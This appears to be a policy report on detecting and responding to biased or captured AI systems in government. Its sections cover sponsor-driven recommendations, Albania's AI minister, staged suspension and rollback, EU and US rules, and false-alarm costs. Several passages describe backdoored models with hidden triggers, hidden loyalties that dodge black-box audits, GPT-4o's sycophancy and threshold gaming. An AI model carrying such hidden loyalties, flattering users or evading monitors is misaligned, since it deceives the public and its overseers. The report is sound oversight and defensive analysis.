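Sponsorship produces much larger effects because the operator asks for them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested ten open models under instructions that gently promoted a sponsor's product. In 100 trials each, the models recommended the product between 17 and 81 per cent of the time. They recommended a payday lender to a user in financial difficulty in 958 of 1,000 trials. A monitor could detect a bias that strong with only a few trials.

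But the bias depended heavily on how the user asked. When the researchers added a short request for a comparison table, 465 of 1,000 answers switched away from the sponsored option and only six switched towards it. An auditor who asks for careful comparisons could therefore miss most of the bias that a hurried official encounters, so the monitor's questions should come from real use.

An audit should ask each question more than once. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 answers to shopping questions and found that chatbots often recommended different products when asked again. The paper also advises auditors to test the version that consumers use, since a developer's programming interface may behave differently.

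Sales figures, like Consult's accuracy scores, don't show whom a system favours. *TourMart* (2026) observes that a travel company sees the same rise in bookings whether its AI agent found customers a better hotel or steered them to one that pays more commission.

### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that a virtual assistant called Diella would become minister for public procurement. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella's stated task was to assess every bid for public contracts objectively so that tenders would be free of corruption.

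It is unclear whether Diella has decided any tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (August 2026) still described tender evaluation as something Diella would do eventually. An Albanian IT expert told DW that there was no public evidence that the system made autonomous decisions. Yet Charter 97 relayed an analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations that credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That praise is hard to assess without a list of the decisions Diella influenced.

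The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which developed Diella, also manages much of the state's digital infrastructure. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The Albanian Mechanism newsletter's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* dates the AKSHI director's arrest to 16 December 2025, about three months after Diella's appointment. According to Tirana Times, prosecutors say the suspects used threats and violence to make rival companies withdraw their appeals, and that some businessmen took part in tenders only for show. The accusations concern people's conduct, not anything Diella produced.

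If Diella had been scoring those tenders, a monitor of its outputs would probably have missed the alleged scheme. If two of three bidders submitted deliberately poor offers to make the competition look real, even a fair system would rank the third first. Swapping the names on the bids wouldn't change the ranking, so a matched-pair test would find no favouritism. Appeals withdrawn under threat would also look like ordinary withdrawals, because the record wouldn't include the threats.

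A monitor might still have found a lead in procurement records, such as the same companies repeatedly winning while their competitors dropped appeals. But both patterns can have innocent explanations, and only investigators could question the companies that had withdrawn. In Albania, the investigators came from a special prosecution unit that the country created in 2019 to fight high-level corruption.

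A monitor could do more about another worry, which Alfapress relayed from the *New York Times*, that someone might program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption. Auditors could take real bids, add the same warning signs to each and vary only the company's name. If Diella flagged the warning signs for every company except one, that would be strong evidence of favouritism. According to Koha, auditors can examine Diella's work, but this test would also require permission to submit invented bids.

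### Which biases are hardest to detect

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank three ways an attacker could bias a model. They consider a broad ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, the easiest to detect. It appears in many answers, so evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about politically sensitive subjects. Tests already exist, including one from the US State Department for Chinese government narratives. Banerjee and Aarne think governments mainly lack the staff and procurement rules to use them, though they accept that people will dispute what counts as neutral.

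They add that removing such a bias is harder, because a model learns from trillions of words or word fragments, and later training may suppress the obvious signs but leave subtler ones. Grok's softened answers after February 2025 could be an example, but xAI has not published enough to tell.

A backdoor is harder to find because it makes a model misbehave only in response to a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a sign that the model is working for a certain organisation. The model can behave well throughout an evaluation that doesn't include the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think such attacks are already feasible.

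In the most sophisticated form of hidden loyalty, a model would pursue someone's interests across many situations without a fixed trigger, and would adapt its behaviour to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that current models weren't capable of this but might be soon. Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a narrower kind of loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* and found that auditors who did not know whom the model favoured failed to detect it.

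The ranking is sensible, but evaluators can miss even an "easy to detect" bias if they don't think to test for the interest it favours. They know to test a Chinese model on Taiwan, but have less reason to test whether a comment sorter favours one of 200 equipment suppliers. Even the bias towards AI developers, which was easy to suspect, took a large experiment to establish.

The refinery case shows how much this knowledge can reduce the number of pairs a monitor needs. Suppose the sorter favours refiners only in comments that name one particular plant, and one comment in a thousand names it. As before, the system splits a fifth of other pairs at random. A betting test on randomly chosen comments would typically need about 1.8 million matched pairs to reach a score of 100, 30 times the number of comments the agency received. If the monitor tested only comments about that plant, and the refiners'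 version won every time, it would need 12 pairs with a stake of 0.5.

An agency can use this to decide where to look. It can separately test the plants, contracts and companies with the most money at stake, though each test then needs a higher alarm threshold. It can also follow up tips from staff, who may know which cases seem odd. But it can't list every condition that might set off a bias, so a clean result applies only to the kinds of case it tested.

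Some decisions are too rare for a monitor to find a statistical pattern, even when everyone knows which interest to watch. An agency might award a refinery inspection contract once every five years. It can run the bids through a copy of its system hundreds of times with the names swapped, but this tests only whether the names affect the result. If someone wrote the scoring criteria to suit one bidder, that bidder would win under any name. To detect this, someone has to read the criteria and find out who wrote them.

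Omissions are hard to detect for a different reason. The monitor needs an independent record of what the system could have included. Users noticed Grok's silence about Musk because they remembered its earlier answers. The refinery agency's log of dropped comments would give the monitor a similar record. No such record would exist for an objection that a resident never sent, or for an appeal that a frightened competitor withdrew.

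Statistical monitoring therefore works best on cases like the March update, which affected thousands of similar comments, favoured an interest the agency could name in advance and changed an output that a program could count. Many government uses of AI fit that description, including sorting comments, ranking benefit claims and screening routine bids. If a bias is confined to a few valuable cases, an agency would do better to spend its money on people who can read the files and question those involved.

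## What should happen when a monitor raises an alarm?

When the refinery monitor raises an alarm, the audit office knows that the sorter favors comments on a refiners' letterhead, but not why. If the office shuts the sorter down at once, it may be disabling a system that hasn't been captured, and staff will be left with thousands of unread comments. If it waits for proof, officials may write the rule from slanted summaries. The agency can instead respond in stages, restricting the system further as the evidence grows.

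### From first notice to return to service

The betting score suits the early stages because one score can have several thresholds. An honest system has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, a 1 per cent chance of reaching 100 and a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching 1,000. If the sorter favours refiners in 60 per cent of split pairs, and the monitor multiplies the score by 1.2 or 0.8 as before, the score typically reaches those thresholds after about 150, 230 and 340 split pairs. The stages below are an example for the refinery agency, and no public body appears to use them.

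| Stage | Evidence that triggers it | Who decides | What does the work meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Score of 20 | Automatic | The sorter, unchanged |
| Human review | Score of 100 | Automatic; audit office staff carry it out | The sorter, while staff reread a daily sample |
| Restricted use | Reviewers find no innocent explanation within two days | Audit office | The sorter groups comments by theme; staff choose objections and write the summary |
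| Suspension | Score of 1,000, and a bias large enough to change the summary | Audit office | Staff, with keyword searches |
| Audit | Any suspension | Audit office, or prosecutors if it finds signs of a crime | Staff |
| Rollback | Auditors know which change caused the bias, and an earlier version passes the tests | Agency, with the audit office's consent | Staff, until the earlier version is ready |
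| Return to service | New tests rule out any lean above the agency's tolerance | Audit office | The restored or repaired sorter, with human readers checking it for a month |

A notice commits nobody to anything, but it gives the audit office time to check that the logs are complete and that someone has kept a copy of the current version. A worsening trend could also justify a notice. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) fit a straight line to the last 50 readings of an index of an AI agent's health and estimate when it will reach zero. An index at 0.4 that falls by 0.01 per reading would reach zero in about 40 readings. They use this estimate only as an early warning, because a straight line overestimates the time left when the decline is speeding up.

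Reviewers should first look for ordinary explanations, such as a test copy that ran with the wrong settings or a refiners' version that always arrived second. They should then repeat the test on new pairs, since the original pairs may have raised the alarm by chance. Other evidence can justify skipping stages. If someone gives the audit office the consultant's email while the score is only 30, the office shouldn't wait for it to reach 1,000.

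The last column is the easiest to neglect. If one person can read 200 comments a day, reading all 60,000 takes 300 working days, or a month for a team of 15. That team could read a random sample of 1,000 in less than a day, but an objection that only ten people raised has about a 15 per cent chance of appearing in it. Staff would also need to search the remaining comments for technical terms and for objections that the sorter had filed under "general sentiment". Stopping work on the rule would favour refiners, who benefit from every month without a tighter soot limit. Whether a suspension is worthwhile depends partly on delays like this and partly on how often alarms are false.

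The agency needs positive evidence that the sorter is impartial before returning it to service, since a test that raises no alarm may have been too short. If 400 split pairs divide evenly, the agency can be about 95 per cent confident that the true share favouring refiners is between 45 and 55 per cent. That rules out the 60 per cent lean but not a 53 per cent lean. Collecting 400 split pairs takes about 2,000 matched pairs, some of which should concern the plants or companies that the auditors found the sorter favouring.

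### Fixing the stages in advance

An agency's leaders may want to skip a stage when an alarm is inconvenient. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a structure that would make this harder, called a governance graph. The graph is a published map of the standings an AI agent can have, such as active, warned or suspended, and the permitted moves between them. Each move has a trigger and a cooldown, the time that must pass before the same move can happen to the same agent again. One program compares the agent's logged behaviour with the rules, and another carries out the move. A permanent log records every step for auditors.

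Pierucci and colleagues write the rules in a grammar from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. A complete rule states whom it binds, what they must or must not do, under what conditions, and what happens if they don't comply. A rule for the refinery agency could read, "Officials must not rely on the sorter's summary while the sorter is suspended, or else the agency must redo the summary before it issues the rule." Without the "or else" clause, officials could ignore the suspension without consequence.

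The simplest graph has two standings, active and suspended, and about three settings to choose. Adding a warning raises the number of settings to about nine, and adding fines raises it to at least 18. More standings allow a milder response to a minor fault but are harder to calibrate and explain. Pierucci and colleagues think market regulation may need many gradations, whereas content moderation may need a quick on-off switch because a gradual response could allow irreversible harm. By that reasoning, an agency should suspend a system that cuts off benefits in fewer steps than one that sorts comments.

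Their framework would need changes before an agency could use it to detect capture. It assumes that an AI agent pursues a goal and will follow the rules if the penalty exceeds what it gains from breaking them. But suspension may not deter the comment sorter. The refiners gain from the bias, so the penalty has to fall on them, their consultant or the vendor, and it has to be large enough to offset the chance of escaping detection. If a weaker rule is worth $10 million to the refiners and the monitor catches the bias 82 per cent of the time, the fine has to be above about $12 million for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. If the monitor catches a subtler bias 13 per cent of the time, the fine has to be above about $77 million.

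In the two-standing graph, an agent returns to service when its suspension runs out. Suspension may deter an agent that wants to keep working, but a biased sorter would return with the same bias. A long cooldown on suspensions would also be a mistake, because the agency couldn't suspend the sorter again if the repair failed. Pierucci and colleagues tested governance graphs against collusion among AI agents in simulated markets, a setting quite different from public administration. They list threshold gaming as a weakness to test for. A consultant who has read the rules might settle for a bias just inside the agency's tolerance.

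Marín and Chaudhary would let automatic controls tighten restrictions but never loosen them, with a complete stop always available as a last resort. Otherwise, an attacker could manipulate the evidence to get restrictions loosened. Their reason applies well to capture, because someone who wants a biased sorter back in service has a strong incentive to make its test results look good. A person should therefore have to approve each move back towards normal use. However, a faulty monitor could keep tightening restrictions until someone intervenes. Marín and Chaudhary describe an implementation but leave evaluating it empirically to later work.

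Stock exchanges have long experience with automatic halts. In the US, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. Traders know the thresholds beforehand, and the halt begins without anyone having to find out why prices fell. Trading stopped in this way four times in March 2020.

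China had a worse experience with a rule, introduced in January 2016, that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator withdrew the rule. Many observers blamed it for making traders rush to sell before the next halt. Officials who know that a comment sorter will be suspended when the monitor's score reaches 1,000 could similarly rush to approve a summary as the score nears that threshold.

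A halt is easier to justify on an exchange, because everyone can see the price and trading usually resumes within minutes. A bias score depends on a disputed baseline, and an auditor needs more than 15 minutes. The agency could still use a short automatic hold. When the score reaches 1,000, the monitor could withhold new summaries from officials for two working days while the audit office decides whether to suspend the sorter. If the office did nothing, the hold would lapse. Letting it lapse breaks Marín and Chaudhary's rule against automatic loosening, but it prevents a faulty monitor from blocking a regulation indefinitely.

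### What European and American rules require

*Article 26* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text as of May 2026, requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to monitor it. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of a kind the Act defines, they must suspend its use and promptly inform the provider and the responsible national authority. This requires much less evidence than the standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss set for capture. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which is short for a monitor that may need to compare this year's outputs with last year's.

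Someone must also be able to stop the system. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output, or use a stop button that halts the system "in a safe state". For a comment sorter, that would presumably mean that unread comments stay in the queue and half-finished summaries don't reach officials.

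The provider must also collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout the system's life, according to the copy of *Article 72* published by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm. *Recital 155*, on the European Commission's site, gives timely corrective action as one purpose of this monitoring. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. In the refinery case, though, the provider itself installed the biased update. National authorities can also demand corrections and, if the operator doesn't make them, restrict or prohibit the system, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 79*.

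Not all of these rules apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu, users' duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (*Article 26*). The site lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for the authorities' powers (*Article 79*).

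The Act may not cover capture even then. Article 79 is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a summary that gives too much weight to refiners doesn't obviously threaten any of them. The list of sensitive uses includes decisions about public benefits but not sorting comments on regulations. A European agency could therefore be legally required to suspend a benefits system that treated foreigners unfairly but not a biased comment sorter.

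In April 2025, the US president's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget, issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum practices to high-impact AI. These include testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Under the memorandum, an agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, but its own chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations.

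The American rule ends a use of AI when the agency has not followed the required practices. An agency could follow all of them and still fail to notice that its AI favours refiners, because the memorandum doesn't require a test for favouritism between companies. The memorandum also counts a use as high-impact only if the output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A sorter that only helps officials read their post probably falls outside this definition.

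### Restoring an earlier version

"Rollback" can mean restoring an earlier model or instruction, running affected cases again, or reversing decisions the agency has already made. Restoring an earlier version is usually the quickest, but the agency should copy the current one first, because the repair could otherwise destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The European Commission's text of *Article 73*, on serious incidents, similarly requires a provider investigating an incident to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

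OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how restoration works in practice. The update made the model flatter whoever was using it, which served no particular interest, so this was not a case of capture. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering users, it encouraged their anger and impulsive plans.

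Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. An agency could likewise make a quick change to limit the damage and then fully restore the previous version, provided it saved the faulty version before changing anything.

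OpenAI had several chances to stop the update before release. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead. It later called this the wrong decision.

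User approval was a poor test because flattery can raise it. An agency could make the same mistake by returning a comment sorter to service because officials liked its summaries. A summary that leaves out awkward objections may well be more pleasant to read. If human reviewers suspect a problem but can't quantify it, the agency should run a new test before overruling them.

OpenAI wanted to remove the flattery, and it controlled the model, the old version and the release process. An agency that rents a model may control none of these, and its vendor may profit from the bias. Both of OpenAI's public accounts of the failure are also self-reports. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so OpenAI had far more users who could notice a fault than any comment sorter would have.

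An earlier version can carry the same bias. OpenAI described the version of GPT-4o it restored as more balanced, but the company had been discussing the model's risk of flattery for some time before the April update. In the refinery case, the February sorter might already favour refiners because it learned from old decisions, or because its developer gave it a hidden loyalty. The March update would then have made an existing bias large enough to detect. Before restoring the February version, the agency should run the matched-pair test on it and on several older ones. If they all fail, the agency needs a different system or human readers.

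Restoring the instructions may not be enough. Grok's answers stayed softer after xAI removed the line that protected Musk and Trump. The agency has to restore everything that affects the output, including the model, the instructions, the search step and any stored memory. It also has to check whether the old version has security holes that a later update closed.

### Re-running cases and reversing decisions

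Once a version has passed the tests, the agency can use it to process the affected comments again. Some results will differ from the original ones by chance. Suppose two runs of the February version differ on whether a reply is needed for 1,200 of 60,000 comments, while the February and March versions differ on 2,100. The auditors can't tell which of the 2,100 differences come from the bias, so people should read all of those comments, beginning with those where the March version favoured a refiner. At 200 comments a day, one reader would need about 11 days.

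A new summary may not undo the effect of the old one. If officials spent a month discussing the refiners' costs, they may read the residents' objections as minor additions to a choice they have already made. The agency could ask officials who never saw the biased summary to read the new one and recommend a limit. If they recommend the same limit, the agency has some reason to keep its decision, but otherwise it has to reconsider.

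Reversing a decision is the hardest kind of rollback because people have acted on it. If the agency has already issued a weaker soot limit, a refinery that had nothing to do with the consultant may have bought filters that meet it, and a tighter limit could make them useless. In the US, an agency generally can't cancel a final rule just by announcing a software fault. It has to propose the change, take comments again and give its reasons, and the refiners can challenge the result in court. US courts sometimes leave a flawed rule in force while the agency repairs it, if cancelling it at once would cause too much disruption.

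Decisions about individuals raise a different problem, because reversing them can hurt people who relied on them. Suppose a biased system wrongly refused some benefit claims and wrongly granted others. The agency can reopen the refusals and pay what it owes without hurting anyone who relied on the original decisions. Taking money back from people who applied honestly and have spent it is much harder to defend, and they would normally have a right to appeal. A sensible default is to correct the decisions that wrongly hurt people and let those who gained innocently keep what they received. That doesn't work when there is only one contract to award, since giving it to the bidder who should have won means taking it from a company that may have hired staff and started work.

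Stock exchanges sometimes reverse completed transactions. During the US crash of 6 May 2010, some shares briefly traded at absurd prices. The exchanges agreed the same day to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those just before the crash. The cutoff was arbitrary, since a sale at a 59 per cent discount still stood. But the exchanges acted within hours, had a record of every trade and could return the money and the shares. An agency that discovers a captured summary a year later has none of these advantages.

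The agency could make its decisions easier to reverse by keeping them provisional until the monitor has tested enough pairs, or by stating in each contract what happens if auditors find that the scoring system was biased. Either approach makes companies slower to invest in filters or staff, because the agency might still change its mind. Provisional decisions make most sense for the first cases after an update.

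### What to publish, and when

A public report should let people work out whether the bias affected their case and what they can do about it. For the refinery sorter, the report should give the dates and versions involved, the size of the bias with its margin of error, the number of comments the sorter wrongly marked or dropped, and the decisions that relied on the summaries. It should explain how the agency chose its baseline, and list which interests the agency tested and which it didn't. It should also state what replaced the sorter, how to ask for a review, and the deadline for asking. If the auditors haven't identified who caused the bias, the report must state this, because readers will otherwise assume it was the refiners.

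OpenAI's longer account is a decent example in some respects. It gives a timeline, a provisional explanation of the cause, the reasons the tests missed the problem and the planned changes. OpenAI also admits that its release notes said too little about the update. But neither of its accounts gives a measurement of how much the model's behaviour changed or mentions contacting people who had acted on the model's advice, and a public agency would have to do both.

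An agency can have good reasons to delay parts of a report. Early publication could prompt a consultant to delete emails, or let a vendor see the test questions and train a system to pass them. It could also damage an innocent company. If half of all alarms are wrong, an agency that names the favoured company after every alarm will name a company wrongly about half the time. An agency with confidential records may also need time to remove personal details and trade secrets.

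However, people can lose their chance to object because of a delay. Someone who wants to challenge a national rule under the US Clean Air Act usually has 60 days to go to court. The law allows later challenges on grounds that arise after that period, but a resident would have to persuade a court that the hidden bias qualified. Delay also suits an agency that would rather publish after an election or a budget vote.

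The AI Act deals with a similar tension by letting a provider file an incomplete report first and a complete one later. The European Commission's text of Article 73 generally gives a provider no more than 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Once notified, the authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures, which the law firm Latham & Watkins notes may include a recall. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes early warning of harmful patterns as one purpose of these reports. But the reports go to the authorities, and Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish them.

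The refinery agency could announce a suspension the same day, giving only the system's name, the affected dates and its replacement. It could publish the measurements within 15 days and the findings about people when the audit ended. An agency that wants more time should need permission from someone outside it. That permission should last for a fixed period, and the public should be able to read the reasons for it afterwards. The agency should also extend any deadline for appeals by the length of the delay.

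### Whether a monitor that can block is part of the government

McCann (2026) argues in *The Two Boundaries* that observing a system is different from governing it. A monitor that only watches can report a harmful action after it has happened. If it also has the authority and means to block the action, McCann says, it becomes a "governance boundary" and is no longer a monitor. This suggests that a monitor able to suspend a public agency's comment sorter is part of the government it was supposed to watch.

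McCann, who works at the software company Mashin, writes about actions such as sending an email or changing a database and explicitly excludes bias in a model's outputs, so part of the argument doesn't apply to capture. If a monitor covers 99 per cent of the routes by which a system can act, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 independent actions escapes it, and a 99.996 per cent chance after 1,000 actions. This matters a great deal if a single escaped action can empty a bank account. But a capture monitor detects a pattern, so it can miss 600 of 60,000 comments at random with almost no loss of statistical power. It fails if the bias is in the 1 per cent it misses, for example in private briefings for the minister.

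McCann also relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour complies with a policy. McCann proposes making every action pass through a gate that checks a simple formal property, such as whether the system has permission for that kind of action. The theorem is no obstacle to a statistical monitor, because the refinery agency only needs to collect good evidence about one program.

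The gate would still help enforce a suspension. No program can reliably decide whether a summary is fair, but a simple one can check whether it came from an approved version of the sorter. If every summary had to pass that check before it reached an official, staff couldn't quietly keep using the March version. McCann warns that most existing agent systems would need rebuilding to work this way throughout. The agency could manage with a gate where summaries enter the official file, although an official could get round it by copying the text into an email.

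The central claim is right about a monitor that can suspend a system by itself. Suspending a system affects who reads the comments and how long the rule takes, and refiners may benefit from the delay. Such a monitor needs a legal basis, published reasons and a way for people to challenge what it does, just as an official with the same power would. McCann points out that a perfectly enforced policy can still be a bad one. For example, a monitor that works as designed could still suspend systems that have not been captured if its baseline is biased.

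Having a person review an alarm before a suspension helps only if that person makes the decision. An audit officer who gets one alarm a year, along with the split pairs and the version history, can judge whether a suspension is justified. An officer who gets 50 a week will probably approve whatever the monitor recommends, so the monitor's recommendations will in practice determine the outcome while the officer takes the blame. The agency can check for this by recording how often officers reject alarms and how long they spend on each. It can also send officers an occasional deliberately false alarm to see whether they notice.

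A monitor that can only delay summaries for two days has less power than one that can suspend the sorter, but a two-day delay could still matter a lot just before a legal deadline. An audit office that wanted to protect a biased sorter could also simply wait for the hold to lapse. The agency should therefore have to publish every hold that lapses without a decision and name the official who was responsible for making it.

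## How often would alarms be false, and what would they cost?

Whether an audit office should suspend a flagged system depends on how likely the alarm is to be right. Suppose a government monitors 1,000 AI systems, of which 10 are captured. Its monitor catches 80 per cent of the captured systems and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 8 of the 10 captured systems and about 50 of the other 990, so only 14 per cent of its 58 alarms are true.

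Catching every captured system would raise the share of true alarms only to 17 per cent, because honest systems outnumber captured ones by 99 to 1. Wrongly flagging fewer honest systems helps much more. If the monitor still catches 80 per cent of captured systems but wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of honest ones, it raises about 13 alarms, and 62 per cent of them are true.

Call the monitor with the 5 per cent rate loose and the one with the 0.5 per cent rate strict. The table gives the share of true alarms for each monitor at three base rates:

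| Captured systems per 1,000 | True alarms, loose monitor | True alarms, strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 14% |
| 10 | 14% | 62% |
| 50 | 46% | 89% |

The real base rate is unknown, but an audit office can still make a rough guess about a particular system. A sorter that received an update last week and whose vendor also works for refiners deserves more suspicion than one that nobody has changed for a year.

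### When to suspend

Let p be the probability that a flagged system is captured. Suspending an honest system costs C, and leaving a captured one running until the audit ends costs L. The expected cost of suspending is (1 − p)C, because the suspension is a mistake only if the system is honest. The expected cost of leaving the system running is pL. Suspending is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

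p > C/(C + L).

Suppose C is $100,000 and L is $400,000. The bar for suspending the system is then 20 per cent. After an alarm from the loose monitor, the expected cost is $86,000 for suspending the system and $56,000 for leaving it running, so the alarm justifies an audit but not a suspension. After an alarm from the strict monitor, the expected cost is about $38,000 for suspending and about $247,000 for leaving it running, so the office should suspend the system.

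The formula assumes that suspending a captured system costs nothing, but staff would still have to read the comments by hand. If the interruption costs $100,000 whether or not the system is captured, the agency should subtract that amount from L before using the formula, which raises the threshold to 25 per cent.

The rule also leaves out partial measures. Suppose staff can reread a sample of the sorter's work for $10,000, and that this would prevent half the harm if the sorter is captured. With the original figures, after an alarm from the loose monitor, rereading has an expected cost of about $38,000, less than suspending the sorter or leaving it alone. Rereading is the cheapest choice whenever the probability of capture is between 5 and 30 per cent, so the probability needed to justify suspension rises from 20 to 30 per cent.

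An average cost may hide harm that can't be undone. A late benefit payment might do most claimants little harm but cause one family to lose its home. But if officials are about to sign a rule based on a biased summary, waiting a week for better evidence could make the suspension pointless because the rule would already be signed. The agency might reasonably delay the signing even if the probability of capture is below the threshold.

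Mistakenly suspending a benefits system harms claimants, whereas leaving a captured one running may harm the whole public, so adding the two harms together is a political choice. The total cost also depends on how many systems the government suspends at once. Fifty agencies that all need temporary staff in the same week will pay more than fifty times what one agency would.

### Michigan's fraud findings

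The nearest evidence on false alarms in government comes from systems that flag people. In 2013, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraud. The computer could find that a claimant had committed fraud and set the penalty without human involvement. The agency ended that practice in August 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

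The fullest official count of MiDAS's errors is in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers 62,784 fraud penalties that people had not appealed. Reviewers reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, or about 70 per cent overall. The often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from an early state review of only some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

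The 70 per cent is the share of accusations that were wrong, so it can be compared with the 86 per cent of the loose monitor's alarms that are false. It doesn't show how often MiDAS flagged honest claimants, because the review counted only people the agency had accused.

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but hadn't intended to commit fraud, so the accusation was false. An audit office would make the same mistake if it treated a measured bias as proof that someone had captured the system.

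Other errors came from a bad rule that spread a person's pay evenly over the quarter. Suppose a woman earned $7,800 in the first six weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging her pay over all 13 weeks makes it look as if she earned $600 a week while claiming to be unemployed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 per cent of the reversals in a batch of 14,454 cases to this averaging, but the later and larger review described it as the less common cause. A Detroit Free Press investigation, carried by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, also found that the system often accused people without having all the information it needed, because of a fault in importing data.

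Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency could collect money before it had properly considered a protest. In December 2014, it told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June and didn't withdraw its finding until September, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). It later returned the money. The court ruled that people in his position could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024.

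### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Dutch affair, it is harder to separate the software's role from that of officials. Niu writes that case officers could rarely overturn the algorithm's label. The government's study of the model, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), gives staff a larger role. From April 2013 to November 2019, the model scored new and changed applications for rent and childcare benefits every month. It sent the ones it rated riskiest to staff, who decided what each person should receive.

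The model selected almost 93,000 applications, and staff cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of them. That rate doesn't show that most of the alarms were right, because reviewers who work to a harsh standard will confirm many false alarms. The study didn't judge whether the selections or the decisions were correct, and the government had already conceded that staff applied the rules too strictly in those years. Some staff stopped a benefit on the day they sent a reminder letter, although the law required them to wait until the deadline in the letter had passed.

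The Dutch privacy regulator ruled in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The 2024 study examined the narrower question of whether staff treated people more harshly when the model had selected them. It compared 1,200 of the model's cases with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign of harsher treatment, although the comparison group for rent benefits was unsuitable. Even a perfect comparison could not have ruled out that staff treated both groups badly.

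Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, the authorities had recognised about 5,500 as victims of the affair by the time of the study. The total number of recognised victims had reached 43,753 by the end of 2025, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report on compensation, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The counts are from different dates, but the gap suggests that most victims got into trouble through other checks. A parliamentary inquiry, the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, concluded that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and to the law.

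Recognised victims have received an average of about €40,400 each. The whole recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government has budgeted about €11.3 billion in all, according to its answers to parliament, *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

The number of victims is disputed. The newspaper NRC reported in 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the responsible minister called this incorrect and incomplete. She said that settling the question would require reassessing every parent, and that she would not put them through it.

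### Accusing a machine instead of a person

A capture monitor flags software rather than people, so its false alarms should do less harm than those in Michigan or the Netherlands. They don't directly take anyone's tax refund or violate anyone's right to due process. Software is also easier to retest. Auditors can give a comment sorter the same comments again the same day, whereas Michigan's reviewers often struggled to get old weekly pay records from employers. Checking 58 suspect systems is also a far smaller job than checking 62,784 suspect claims.

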